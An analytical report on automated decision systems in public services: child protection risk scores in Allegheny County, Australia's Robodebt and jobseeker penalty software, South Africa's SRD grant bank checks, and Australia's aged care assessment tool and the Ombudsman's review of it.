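The evidence on inequality is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Without the score, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families suffered more harm than other children, and Black children appeared to as well. These gaps were 50 to 80 per cent smaller when teams could see the score, but the reductions were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to an error in how their software combined the estimates.

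The score seems to have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black families. In the control group, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk scores than other children with similar scores. When teams could see the scores, this gap almost disappeared. However, the trial included only about 170 Black children, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23.

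### How the teams used the score

The teams did not use the score to rank families. They investigated about the same share of families with the score as without it, and children with high scores were hardly more likely to be investigated than children with low ones. The teams had good reasons to dismiss some families with high scores. The law allows an investigation only if the allegation would amount to abuse or neglect, and the agency had already investigated 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children in the previous year.

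The teams investigated the same number of children but chose different ones. The children they decided not to investigate went on to suffer somewhat less harm than the equivalent children in the control group, which suggests that teams overlooked fewer children in danger. Investigators, who did not see the score, found injuries among 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent in the control group.

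A possible explanation comes from the teams' notes, which were more likely to mention siblings, custody and changes over time when the score was available. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history, which left teams more time to consider whether the new allegation fitted it. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or discussed the case for at least 15 minutes. The score may therefore have helped mainly by directing teams' attention, and a written summary of the family's history might have helped in some of the same ways.

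### Joint decisions and the score alone

The trial compared teams that had the score with teams that did not. It could not test the score without a team because the law barred the county from choosing families by score alone. Grimon and Mills therefore used the control group to simulate an algorithm that always selects the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores for investigation.

When the team and the simulated algorithm agreed about a child, the child's actual outcome could stand for both. When only the team chose to investigate, Grimon and Mills assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the algorithm. When only the algorithm would have investigated, nobody could know how much the visit would have helped, so they tried a range of values. They calculated the child's outcome as

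max(actual harm − assumed benefit of an investigation, lowest possible harm)

Teams with the score did slightly better than this simulated algorithm unless the assumed benefit was very large, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's claim that people and the algorithm together would outperform the algorithm alone is therefore uncertain when the outcome is harm to children. However, the algorithm did not outperform the teams even though the simulation gave it a generous advantage.

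The evidence is stronger on who would be investigated, because this calculation doesn't require guessing how much a visit helps. Relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams investigated without the score. Low-income families tend to appear more often in official records, so a model that relies on past contact with the authorities can overestimate the danger to their children.

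Grimon and Mills also asked whether the county should require an investigation for every child with the highest score, 20. Allegheny County requires one for high scores unless a supervisor approves an exception. Without the tool, children with a score of 20 whose cases the teams had dismissed later suffered about 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. With the tool, the difference was about 0.1. Teams using the tool had already found most of the children whom such a rule would have protected, so the rule would mainly have added investigations.

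### Why officials did better than people in experiments

The most important difference is probably how much information the workers had. In the SNAP experiment, caseworkers had only the question and the suggestion, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up, so they could recognise a wrong suggestion only if they already knew the rule. In Allegheny County, workers could hear the allegation and read the correct records. Colorado's designers limited the information the model used, partly to remind teams that they had information it lacked.

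The time spent on each decision also matters. The caseworkers spent about 37 seconds on a typical question, while about a quarter of the Colorado discussions lasted 15 minutes or more. Several people took part in each discussion, so one could object if the others trusted the score too much. Equity improved more in larger teams by some measures, but the county did not choose team sizes at random.

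Training explains only part of these results. The participants who estimated apartment prices were amateurs, but the SNAP caseworkers had an average of four years' experience, and the more experienced ones did only slightly better. Allegheny's call workers had practice in making the same decision without help, which may matter more. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not know whether staff hired after the tool was introduced would have resisted the faulty scores as well as these workers did.

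Officials are also responsible for real people. An online participant who misjudges an apartment loses nothing, while a hotline worker who dismisses a call may later learn that a child has died. Grimon and Mills warn that the results of online experiments, such as one published by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in 2019, may not apply to complex social services. Responsibility can also make officials guard against one kind of error more than the other. Allegheny's workers corrected scores that were too low more often than scores that were too high, as one would expect if they feared missing a child in danger more than troubling a family unnecessarily. In a benefits office where managers blame staff mainly for missed fraud, the same caution could lead staff to confirm false alarms.

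Neither child protection study varied these conditions separately, so the explanations are plausible guesses. The studies also did not compare a readable model with an unreadable one. Workers in both counties saw a number without an explanation, and they probably benefited from having a separate source of facts. An agency that wants staff to catch errors in individual cases may therefore gain more by giving them the claimant's documents, a phone and enough time than by showing them the model's weights.

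These conditions take a lot of staff time. If five people spent ten minutes on each of the 1,000 flagged claims in the earlier example, the reviews would take 833 hours, two-thirds more than if one person spent 30 minutes on each. An agency could reserve team reviews for complicated cases, where the Colorado teams gained most from the score. It could also hide the score in a small random sample of cases, as Colorado did for its control group, so that staff keep practising without it and the agency can check whether it still helps.

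## Inquiries into simple automated rules in Australia and South Africa

Researchers could study the child protection tools because the counties gave them data. An agency whose system may be unlawful has less reason to cooperate, so people often learn why a benefit system failed only after a court or official inquiry examines it. These bodies can demand documents, question officials under oath and rule on whether a system was legal. In Australia and South Africa, they have examined three systems whose rules almost anyone could understand.

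The largest investigation was the royal commission on Robodebt, which the Australian government set up in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes. According to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the government produced more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses testified over 303 hours. Former prime minister Scott Morrison testified that he had been advised that income averaging was established practice. The Goulburn Post reported that the commission rejected this evidence as untrue, a finding that no test on past records could have produced.

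Inquiries such as royal commissions cannot show how well simple systems usually work, because governments hold inquiries into systems that have failed. A court can also rule a system unlawful without working out how many people it has harmed.

### How averaging created false debts

Robodebt was meant to recover government overpayments to benefit recipients since the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on income averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. This method spreads a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, although the benefit depends on what they earned in each fortnight.

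Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight minus half her earnings, and never less than zero.

| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she was entitled to | A$0 | A$600 |
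| Benefit calculated from the average | Not claimed | A$100 |

The agency correctly paid her A$7,800. Averaging makes it look as if she was entitled to only A$1,300, so she appears to owe A$6,500.

The calculation uses her correct annual income and divides it correctly, but it wrongly assumes that she earned the same amount every fortnight. That assumption is true for people with steady earnings. Under this formula, averaging also gives the right total for someone who was on benefit all year and never earned enough to lose it entirely. If she had earned A$400 in half of the fortnights and nothing in the others, her benefit would have averaged A$500 with either method. An agency could therefore test averaging on thousands of such people without finding a fault.

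The false debts fell on people who moved between work and benefits or had irregular earnings. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation, points out that students were especially exposed because the academic and tax years do not coincide. The article, by an expert who wrote a report for the commission, concludes that averaging was completely inconsistent with the social security policies of Australian governments since the 1980s.

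### From a mismatch to a demand for money

A caseworker with the woman's payslips would have seen at once that she earned nothing while receiving benefits. But the scheme allowed the agency to raise a debt from averaged income without other evidence. The royal commission concluded that the automation, by "removing the human element", was a key factor in the harm.

Claimants then had to disprove debts that the agency had not established. SBS's Russian-language report *Отчет Королевской комиссии по схеме Robodebt* describes a mother of three who started receiving benefits in 2016 after her husband died unexpectedly. A letter said she owed A$3,000, asked her to check her income details and threatened court action if she did not pay quickly. She tried to reach a legal centre, but gave up because of the waiting list and borrowed money to pay. Other claimants could face questions about wages from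 five years earlier, for which few people would still have every payslip.

SBS reports that the government expected to recover about A$1.5 billion, while an Independent Australia opinion article, *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, mentions a saving of A$1 billion. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. SBS puts the number of people pursued at almost 500,000. Either count gives an average of roughly A$4,000 per person. A scheme like this can look efficient for years because every false debt paid counts as money recovered.

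Some claimants had their debts overturned. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued even though tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous cases and several oversight agencies held inquiries. Tribunals could cancel individual debts, but the agency kept sending letters to other people. Case-level oversight therefore helped claimants who appealed, but not those who paid because they believed the letter.

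In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income, and that year the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced all debts based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. SBS reports that the settlement was A$112 million. The widow who had borrowed to pay her debt was among those who received no compensation from it.

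The commission reported in July 2023 and made 57 recommendations. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted its verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission had heard from mothers whose children died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Holmes concluded that there was no practical way to set up a compensation scheme for everyone.

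Holding individuals responsible took longer. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia’s anti-corruption body fell* reports that the agency's inspector then found its head had committed misconduct by not fully removing himself from the decision. A new investigation heard 39 witnesses in private. It found that two of the six had acted corruptly, but no prosecution followed, according to On Line Opinion's *Australia’s anti-corruption commissions have gone too far*.

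### Fast payments in the pandemic

Months after the government abandoned Robodebt, the same agency, now called Services Australia, had to deal with more than a million people who had lost their work in the lockdown. By its own account, it processed 1.3 million unemployment claims in 55 days, which would normally have taken two and a half years.

This figure counts all finished claims, whether or not they were decided correctly, and software was probably not the only reason for the speed. Four years later, the agency had a backlog of 1.35 million claims of various kinds. It cut this to about 460,000 in under six months, a reduction the minister responsible credited to 3,000 extra staff, according to the Department of Social Services' *Landmark investment in Services Australia delivers major improvements for all Australians*.

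Even so, it is safer for an agency to grant money quickly than to recover it quickly. If it wrongly grants someone A$1,200, taxpayers share the loss and she can pay her rent while staff check her claim, whereas a household wrongly made to repay A$1,200 bears the whole loss, perhaps years after spending the money. New claimants are also more likely to still have the relevant payslips than people who receive a letter about work they did long ago.

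Wrongful grants still cost a lot. If 5 per cent of the 1.3 million claims had been wrongly granted, at A$600 each, the government would have lost A$39 million every fortnight. A mistaken grant can also harm the recipient if the agency later demands the money back. Paying first and checking afterwards protects people only if the later check is sound, which Robodebt was not.

A wrongful refusal harms a poor household in much the same way as a false debt, because both deprive it of money it is entitled to. An agency that needs to decide claims quickly could therefore let software approve clear claims but send apparent refusals to staff.

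### A discretion that never reached the software

Australian jobseekers must complete tasks such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, they receive a demerit for each failure without a valid reason. After five demerits, officials assess whether the person can meet the requirements. If so, the person enters a penalty zone, where the first further failure costs one week's payment, the second costs two weeks' payment, and the third leads to cancellation. They must then wait four weeks and apply again, which costs them about A$1,430 even at the lowest payment rate.

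Until April 2022, the law required officials to impose the penalty if a person in this zone had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law. A government memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. Officials now had to decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, whether cancellation was appropriate.

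The software still allowed for only the first question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the software automatically cancelled a payment once an official had found no reasonable excuse and recorded the failure. Staff did not consider the second question either. The Ombudsman found that the agencies had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, though some of them might have lost their payments anyway if an official had considered their circumstances.

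Nobody decided to ignore the new law. The employment department, which was responsible for the policy, believed the amendment merely supported existing practice. Its policy team assumed its lawyers understood the automated process, and the lawyers assumed the policy team understood the amendment. Services Australia, which made the decisions, asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and called a meeting on the draft bill "critically important". After the department repeated that nothing would change, Services Australia apparently raised no further concerns.

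Later checks did not find the fault. The department tested its software against its own business rules, but the Ombudsman could not confirm that anyone had tested it against the law. Services Australia had a process for finding decisions without legal support, but that process was based on the assumption that the law supported the cancellations. The department learned of the problem in September 2023, from outside lawyers who were advising it on something else. It then took almost ten months to stop the cancellations. The Ombudsman criticised the department for leaving jobseekers to bear the risk during this time, especially after it received draft legal advice in March 2024.

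The list of penalties was short, but the system behind it was complex. In 2020 the department found an error that kept people in the penalty zone too long, and a second error later had the same effect. Together they affected 1,165 people. The repairs caused a third error, which led to 99 wrong penalties. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte reviewed the software, found it increasingly unstable and could not vouch for its decisions.

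Parliament had also ordered the department to adopt digital protections covering fairness, transparency and human rights. The department drafted them but postponed adoption after the Robodebt report, so that they would fit a future government-wide policy. More than three years after Parliament's order, jobseekers still did not have them.

DEWR responded in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, promising to remove automated decisions where the law requires it and to compensate the people most likely to have suffered from unlawful cancellations. A second Ombudsman report, in December 2025, criticised how the department was correcting its mistakes. According to *Vague and incoherent*, a statement by the campaign group Antipoverty Centre, the Ombudsman found the process burdensome and neither fair nor reasonable.

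### Bank checks and barred evidence in South Africa

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people of working age who had lost their income in the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month to adults whose income is below R624. Applicants must apply online, declare their income and answer questions about it. The agency then checks their bank accounts and several government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. The regulations call these checks a "proxy means test", although the checks do not use a household formula.

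The bank check counts the money that arrived in a month, regardless of why it was sent. Suppose an unemployed man's sister sends him R700 to buy medicine for their mother. The deposit is R76 above the limit, so he appears to have enough to live on. The databases can be out of date, so a person who lost her job last year may still appear in them as employed. Under regulations from April 2022, the bank result prevailed if the two checks disagreed.

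Applicants had 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal, but an appeal could hardly correct such a mistake because they could not submit any evidence or information that they had not provided with the application. The man could not, for example, send the tribunal a note from his sister or the receipt for the medicine.

The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants challenged these rules in the High Court in Pretoria with 79 sworn statements from applicants. The Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of income. It argued that without the check the state would in effect have to pay everyone, and that appeals could deal with wrongful refusals. But the government conceded in court that the appeals were too narrow and should allow new evidence.

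In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) accepted that the state needs safeguards against fraud and waste, but held that they must be reasonable and fair, and that the state may not use them to save money by excluding eligible people. He ruled that "income" means regular money from work or investments, and that "financial support" means regular support to which a person has a right. A single gift, or money held for someone else, counts as neither. The government had warned that such a definition would add tens of billions of rand to the cost of the grant.

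Twala also rejected the rule that people could apply only online. The government had suggested that applicants in rural areas could borrow a smartphone from a friend, a relative or their chief, but he pointed out that many poor people lack internet access or the skills to use it. The organisations also wanted him to strike out questions about gifts and other help, but he found them legitimate, provided the agency does not treat all such money as income.

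Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) reports that the court found both the bank verification and the flawed database checks unlawful. The law firm Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025) explains that the court also ordered the government to allow new evidence on appeal.

The case does not establish how often the checks were wrong. The organisations cited a 2021 estimate that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35 per cent. This was an informed guess that researchers based on how often people moved in and out of work and on officials' remarks that the unemployment data were one to two years old, without counting actual wrong decisions.

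The government estimated that 18.3 million people were eligible for the grant, and in March 2023 it approved 8.3 million out of 14 million applications. Even if everyone it approved was eligible, the grant missed about 55 per cent of eligible people. Enrolment figures do not show why, but at least 4.3 million of those missed had not applied, so the bank and database checks could not have excluded them. Online-only applications may have kept some of them away.

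Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that, for the government's appeal, the organisations cited a 33 per cent error rate in the databases and a 99 per cent rejection rate for appeals to the tribunal. A tribunal that is not allowed to see new evidence will reject most appeals even if many of the original decisions were wrong, so the high rejection rate does not prove that an agency almost always decides correctly.

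Twala gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025 because of the case's complexity and seriousness. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, according to Bizcommunity's *Sassa’s R370-a-month grant has its day in the Supreme Court of Appeal*, so the High Court's findings could still change. The Treasury says the country cannot afford to comply with the ruling. The organisations' lawyer replied that the government had never spent the grant's full budget, according to SABC News' *IEJ says SRD grant income assessment is exclusionary* (2026).

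### Who had the facts and who could act

All three systems used readable rules, but the people who knew the relevant facts had little power to change the result. Robodebt claimants knew when they had worked, but had to find old records and persuade the agency that had sent the demand. An Australian official might learn that a jobseeker had arrived a few hours late, but could not keep her payment going without accepting her excuse. In South Africa, the tribunal could reverse a refusal, but applicants could not show it the evidence it needed.

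Readable rules helped critics. A lawyer could show by hand that averaging produced false debts, whereas tribunals would probably have found it harder to see what was wrong if a learned model had produced them. Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going for almost three more years. Claimants lacked someone who had the power to stop the whole scheme and was willing to use it.

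A small audit could have shown that averaging produced false debts before the first letters went out. Even if only one debt in ten had been false, a random sample of 50 would have had a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). Staff would have had to obtain 50 people's payslips to check the debts. The same audit would not have worked for the Targeted Compliance Framework if the reviewers had shared the department's misunderstanding of the law, so they would have had to compare the software with the statute itself.

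Outsiders can examine a simple rule only if they know that an agency uses it. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that in October 2025 Australia's information commissioner reviewed 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) reports that the government already uses an aged care tool whose results assessors are not allowed to correct, and that it has not said when it will publish a draft of its planned legal framework for automated decisions.

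## Australia's aged care assessment tool and the Ombudsman's findings

Since November 2025, Australia's government has used the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much help at home an older person gets and how soon. A trained assessor interviews each applicant but cannot change the tool's result, so the assessor has less control than it seems. The tool applies written rules, which seems to make it a simple model, but for the first eleven months the department did not publish how the rules worked.

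### From an interview to a sum of money

The assessor, who works for an organisation contracted by the health department, asks about the person's physical, cognitive and social needs. The health policy researcher Hal Swerissen explains in Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* that the interview combines 11 instruments that researchers had validated separately.

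An algorithm then turns the answers into one of eight funding levels in the Support at Home programme, from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8. *Aged care single assessment system*, a page by the national audit office (ANAO), describes this algorithm as rules-based. Another algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money. According to Socialmag's *Aide à domicile*, the assessor still helps prepare the care plan and approves some services, but only within the limits of the software's result.

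A single answer could change a person's level. In an invented points system, level 4 starts at 30 points and level 5 at 36, and a man scores 35. He was embarrassed to admit that his daughter lifts him out of the bath, so he told the assessor that he can get out alone. The true answer would have added two points and moved him to level 5.

Swerissen estimates that a one-level mistake changes a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, depending on the level. If care costs A$100 an hour, that is roughly one to four hours of care a week.

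He argues that the best way to set the levels would be to assess many people, find out what care they need, and check whether the care they receive leads to good results. He knows of no public evidence that the government did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with given answers would need. Officials in Catalonia set the points for jobseekers in much the same way, and their rules did badly when researchers tested them. The Australian experts' estimates may be much better, but only a similar test could show that.

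Swerissen also warns that the errors of the 11 instruments compound. If each had a 5 per cent chance of giving a wrong result, 43 per cent of people would have at least one wrong result (1 − 0.95¹¹). The effect on a person's level depends on how the rules use the results. If the rules add up the scores, errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, and many of the rest will be too small to move anyone to another level. If a single instrument decides which set of rules applies, one error in that instrument may be enough to move someone to another level.

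### How assessors lost the override

The government introduced the tool on 1 July 2024, more than a year before Support at Home began in November 2025. In *New tool to improve aged care assessments*, Anika Wells, the minister at the time, presented it as a way for assessors to collect more complete information. Earlier versions let assessors override results they disagreed with. The government removed this function before Support at Home began, so assessors now enter the answers and have to accept the resulting level, even if they judge it to be clinically wrong (HelloCare, 2026).

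Swerissen says the government did this against expert advice. According to Aged Care Guide, a Senate hearing revealed that nobody had consulted care providers or consumer advocates before the change.

The government's reason was consistency. Australia previously had three separate assessment arrangements, and older people often moved between organisations as their needs changed. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *About the Single Assessment System for aged care* says this made assessments inconsistent. The department also argues that a standard method distributes limited funding fairly.

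This argument has some force because many people are competing for the same help. According to the audit office, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. Parliament of Australia's *Aged care service delivery*, a Senate committee report, puts the number of people waiting for either an assessment or a care package at over 200,000. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC story, reports that by 30 June 2026 more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages, while over 106,000 were still waiting for the level of help the government had approved. More than 6,400 people had died while waiting, though some would have died when they did even with care.

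A common set of questions and a single assessment organisation for each person can shorten these waits, but removing the override does little to shorten them. If assessors overrode one result in ten and spent an hour recording their reasons each time, this would add about 11,300 hours of work, or seven person-years, across all 113,150 people in the queue. The software could still calculate every level immediately. The case against overrides therefore depends much more on fairness and cost than on speed.

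### Requests for review

In the five months after the tool began setting funding levels, 989 people asked for a review, compared with 170 in the whole of the 2024–25 financial year. The monthly rate rose about fourteenfold. *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by the opposition politician David Batt, reports these figures, which officials gave to the Senate. Some of the increase may be due to press coverage or to people comparing their new level with their old one, which was on a four-level scale.

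Requests are still rare. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and if they kept up that pace, about 1.2 per cent of assessments led to a request. But an older person who is ill may not have the strength to make one. Swerissen adds that families often don't know which answers determined the result, so they can't tell whether there is anything to correct.

Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests for review. Reviewers confirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers changed or set aside the decision in 24 per cent of all requests, but in 59 per cent of those where they either confirmed or changed it. Neither figure is the tool's error rate, because people with a bad result are more likely to ask for a review. But the second suggests that a family with a serious complaint has a good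 chance of getting the decision changed if it can complete the process.

In Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool*, assessors said the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement. Lynda Henderson, who helped design it, said she felt "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's advisory panel on aged care, compared it to Robodebt. The comparison applies more to the lack of human control than to the calculations, since nobody has shown that these rules contain an error as plain as Robodebt's income averaging.

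The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* was written by a woman whose partner has a brain tumour. Her partner was at level 3 of four under the old programme and is now at level 3 of eight, with much less support. She says they can no longer afford the physiotherapy that keeps her partner walking. An assessor visiting their home might have seen what would happen without it, but could not have included that in the calculation.

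### What the Ombudsman found

In April 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation into Australia's aged care assessment tool. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called for human oversight and accessible reviews. Anderson published his report on 26 October and concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably.

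The Ombudsman's findings concern the law, the explanations, the consultation and the checks. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or count how many people got a wrong one, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He said that many results raised serious questions, and that a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent. That judgement is about whether the public has grounds to trust the tool, and it could be right even if most of the levels the tool assigned are correct.

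One complaint came from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease. The system gave her a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs. When a person's condition is getting worse, their assessed funding level may be out of date by the time the money arrives.

Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that Anderson wrote that the department had not understood what legal framework it was supposed to create, and that it did not understand key parts of the one it had created and might still not. A year earlier, his office had found a similar failure behind the unlawful cancellation of jobseekers' payments.

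The department defended its preparations by citing 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that it used to adjust the funding algorithm. This seems to contradict the evidence at the Senate hearing that nobody had tried out the algorithm before its launch. Anderson explained that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* reports that he found no meaningful consultation on the current model.

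A trial of questions can show whether older people understand them and how long the interview takes, but not whether the answers lead to the right amount of money under rules the department wrote later. The 200,000 assessments are more useful, because the department could have used them to predict how many people would fall into each level. But to learn whether level 3 funding pays for enough care, it would have had to follow people after they started receiving it.

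Anderson also criticised the department for not making sure that the organisations carrying out assessments met the quality-control terms of their contracts, and for not checking that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications. The department also made too little use of complaints to find faults in the system.

The Ombudsman made ten recommendations. The one that drew the most attention was to change the law so that the officials responsible for an assessment can replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. He also called for an independent clinical evaluation, a full review of the assessment laws and the rules behind the algorithm, clearer explanations of how to seek a review, and stronger audits.

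### How written rules became a black box

Anderson said the tool will remain a "technological black box" unless the department explains more about it. The published information did not adequately explain how the tool turned answers into a result. The obstacle was secrecy rather than complexity, because people wrote the rules and could in principle have published them.

The Robodebt royal commission recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, tell people how to seek a review, and publish their business rules and algorithms. It also recommended that a body monitor and audit these decisions. Anderson found that the department had followed neither recommendation.

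On 6 October, less than three weeks before Anderson's report came out, the department published information about the funding algorithm. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the results. Experts could test this by taking the recorded answers of, say, 100 consenting people, working out each person's level by hand and comparing it with the official one. If the levels differed for ten people, either the published rules would be incomplete or the software would not be following them.

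Publication alone does little to help most applicants. A woman who wants to know why she is at level 3 also needs her recorded answers and an explanation of which ones kept her below level 4. Without the answers, she cannot tell whether the assessor wrote "sometimes" when she said "always".

Swerissen uses "black box" more broadly to include the missing evidence on care and outcomes. Even if people could use the rules to recalculate every level, they still wouldn't know whether someone at level 3 can live safely at home. The department could end the secrecy quickly, but a study of outcomes would take years.

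### Would an override bring back inconsistency?

The algorithm gives two people the same level if their assessors record the same answers, but people with the same needs can get different levels if their assessors record different answers. One assessor may write that a man needs "some help" with washing, while another may write "full help" after watching him try to lift his arm. This disagreement leads to a difference in funding. The tool also gives two women with the same answers the same level, even if one has a disease that will soon leave her unable to walk.

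To learn how much variation the tool has removed, the department could send two assessors separately to the same few hundred people and compare the resulting levels. If the levels often differed, the tool would not be producing the consistency that the ban on overrides is meant to protect. The department also blames the old inconsistency on separate assessment pathways, which it has since merged. The merger should reduce inconsistency whether or not assessors can override the tool.

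The ban may also lead assessors to hide their use of discretion. An assessor who thinks a result is too low, and isn't allowed to change it, can alter answers until the level rises. There is no evidence of how often this happens, if it does. An auditor can examine the record left by an open override, but an altered answer looks like any other.

Overrides would still cause some inconsistency. One organisation's assessors might raise the level of 30 per cent of their clients and another's only 5 per cent. Families who argue well might get more than families who accept what they are told. Not allowing overrides protects assessors from pressure to raise a client's level and stops quieter families from being disadvantaged by it.

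To see when overrides do more good than harm, suppose the algorithm gets 200 of 1,000 levels wrong and assessors override 150 results. For simplicity, assume each override either corrects a wrong level or makes a right one wrong.

| | Errors corrected | Correct results spoiled | Wrong levels afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Careful assessors | 110 | 40 | 130 |
| Careless assessors | 50 | 100 | 250 |

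Overrides reduce the number of wrong levels if more than half of them are right. Earlier research gives reasons to expect either result. Dawes found that even crude scores tend to beat expert intuition, but child protection workers in Allegheny County corrected many faulty scores because they had other information about the family. Like those workers, aged care assessors have other information, because they have met the person and often seen the home. However, the department did not check all of their qualifications, and the quality of an override depends on the person who makes it. If the department restores the override, it should first make sure that assessors are qualified.

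Cost is the stronger objection. Assessors meet the person in need but not the others in the queue, so they would probably raise levels more often than lower them. The average difference between neighbouring levels is about A$9,600 a year. Raising 10,000 people by one level would cost about A$96 million a year, enough for almost 9,000 new packages at level 1.

But money does not seem to have been the main limit recently. HeadTopics reports that Centre Alliance MP Rebekha Sharkie claimed in Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. Aged care minister Sam Rae blamed a lack of capacity among providers, although an industry body said providers could have served another 30,000 people. If Rae is right, raising one person's level could still take a carer's hours from somebody else.

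The department could measure most of this before Parliament changes the law. It could let assessors record the level they would have chosen, without changing the result, and ask a second assessor to judge a sample of the disputed cases without seeing the tool's level or the first assessor's. After a few months it would know how often assessors disagree with the tool, how often they are right and what their choices would cost. It would also learn which rules cause most of the disputes, and could correct those rules for everyone, including people whose assessors never objected.

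### Exceptional cases or a general power

The government began to respond before Anderson reported. In June 2026 it started a rapid review of the algorithm without publicity, according to SBS News' *Never seen anything so complicated* (2026). The article also described a man who died after the system gave him low priority. In July the government announced that assessors could refer results to the department if they thought them wrong, but Anderson doubted that this was enough. On 16 October it announced a way to have results reviewed in exceptional circumstances, which is expected to open in January 2027.

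The department only "noted" the recommendation for a general override and pointed to its new, narrower process for complex cases. A central team would probably be more consistent than assessors across the country, and would see enough cases to spot patterns. But a result can be wrong even when the applicant's circumstances are ordinary. If the rules give slightly too little to people with early dementia, thousands of applicants could each be placed one level too low, with no obvious reason to use the new process.

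Rae and health minister Mark Butler acknowledged that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right". They have announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, and plan to publish its report in the first half of 2027. The review could provide the clinical test that Anderson did not carry out, if the reviewers compare the levels with the care people turn out to need.

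The opposition wants to change the law sooner. Senator Anne Ruston introduced the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026, which would let assessors change a result they judge inaccurate. The bill would also require notices to explain how the assessor used the tool, and would allow anyone assessed since November 2025 to seek a new assessment (HelloCare, 2026). According to the petition, the Senate has passed the bill but the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

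The bill's test of inaccuracy is narrower than the Ombudsman's test of a person's "best interests". Almost anyone who needs care would be better off with more of it, so an assessor applying the Ombudsman's test could justify raising nearly every level. Under the bill, an assessor must show that a result is inaccurate by pointing to a need that the tool missed or misjudged. This seems easier to apply consistently, and a reviewer could check it against the written reasons.

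In November 2026 the Senate committee examining Support at Home published an interim report with 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to allow overrides at the point of assessment. It also asked the department to review what older people pay towards services such as cleaning and cooking, because some may put off care they cannot afford, even with the right level of funding. The committee's chair, Penny Allman-Payne of the Greens, accuses the government of rationing care. Labor senators are withholding comment until the final report, which the committee now plans to deliver in November 2027.

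## Audits of learned fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

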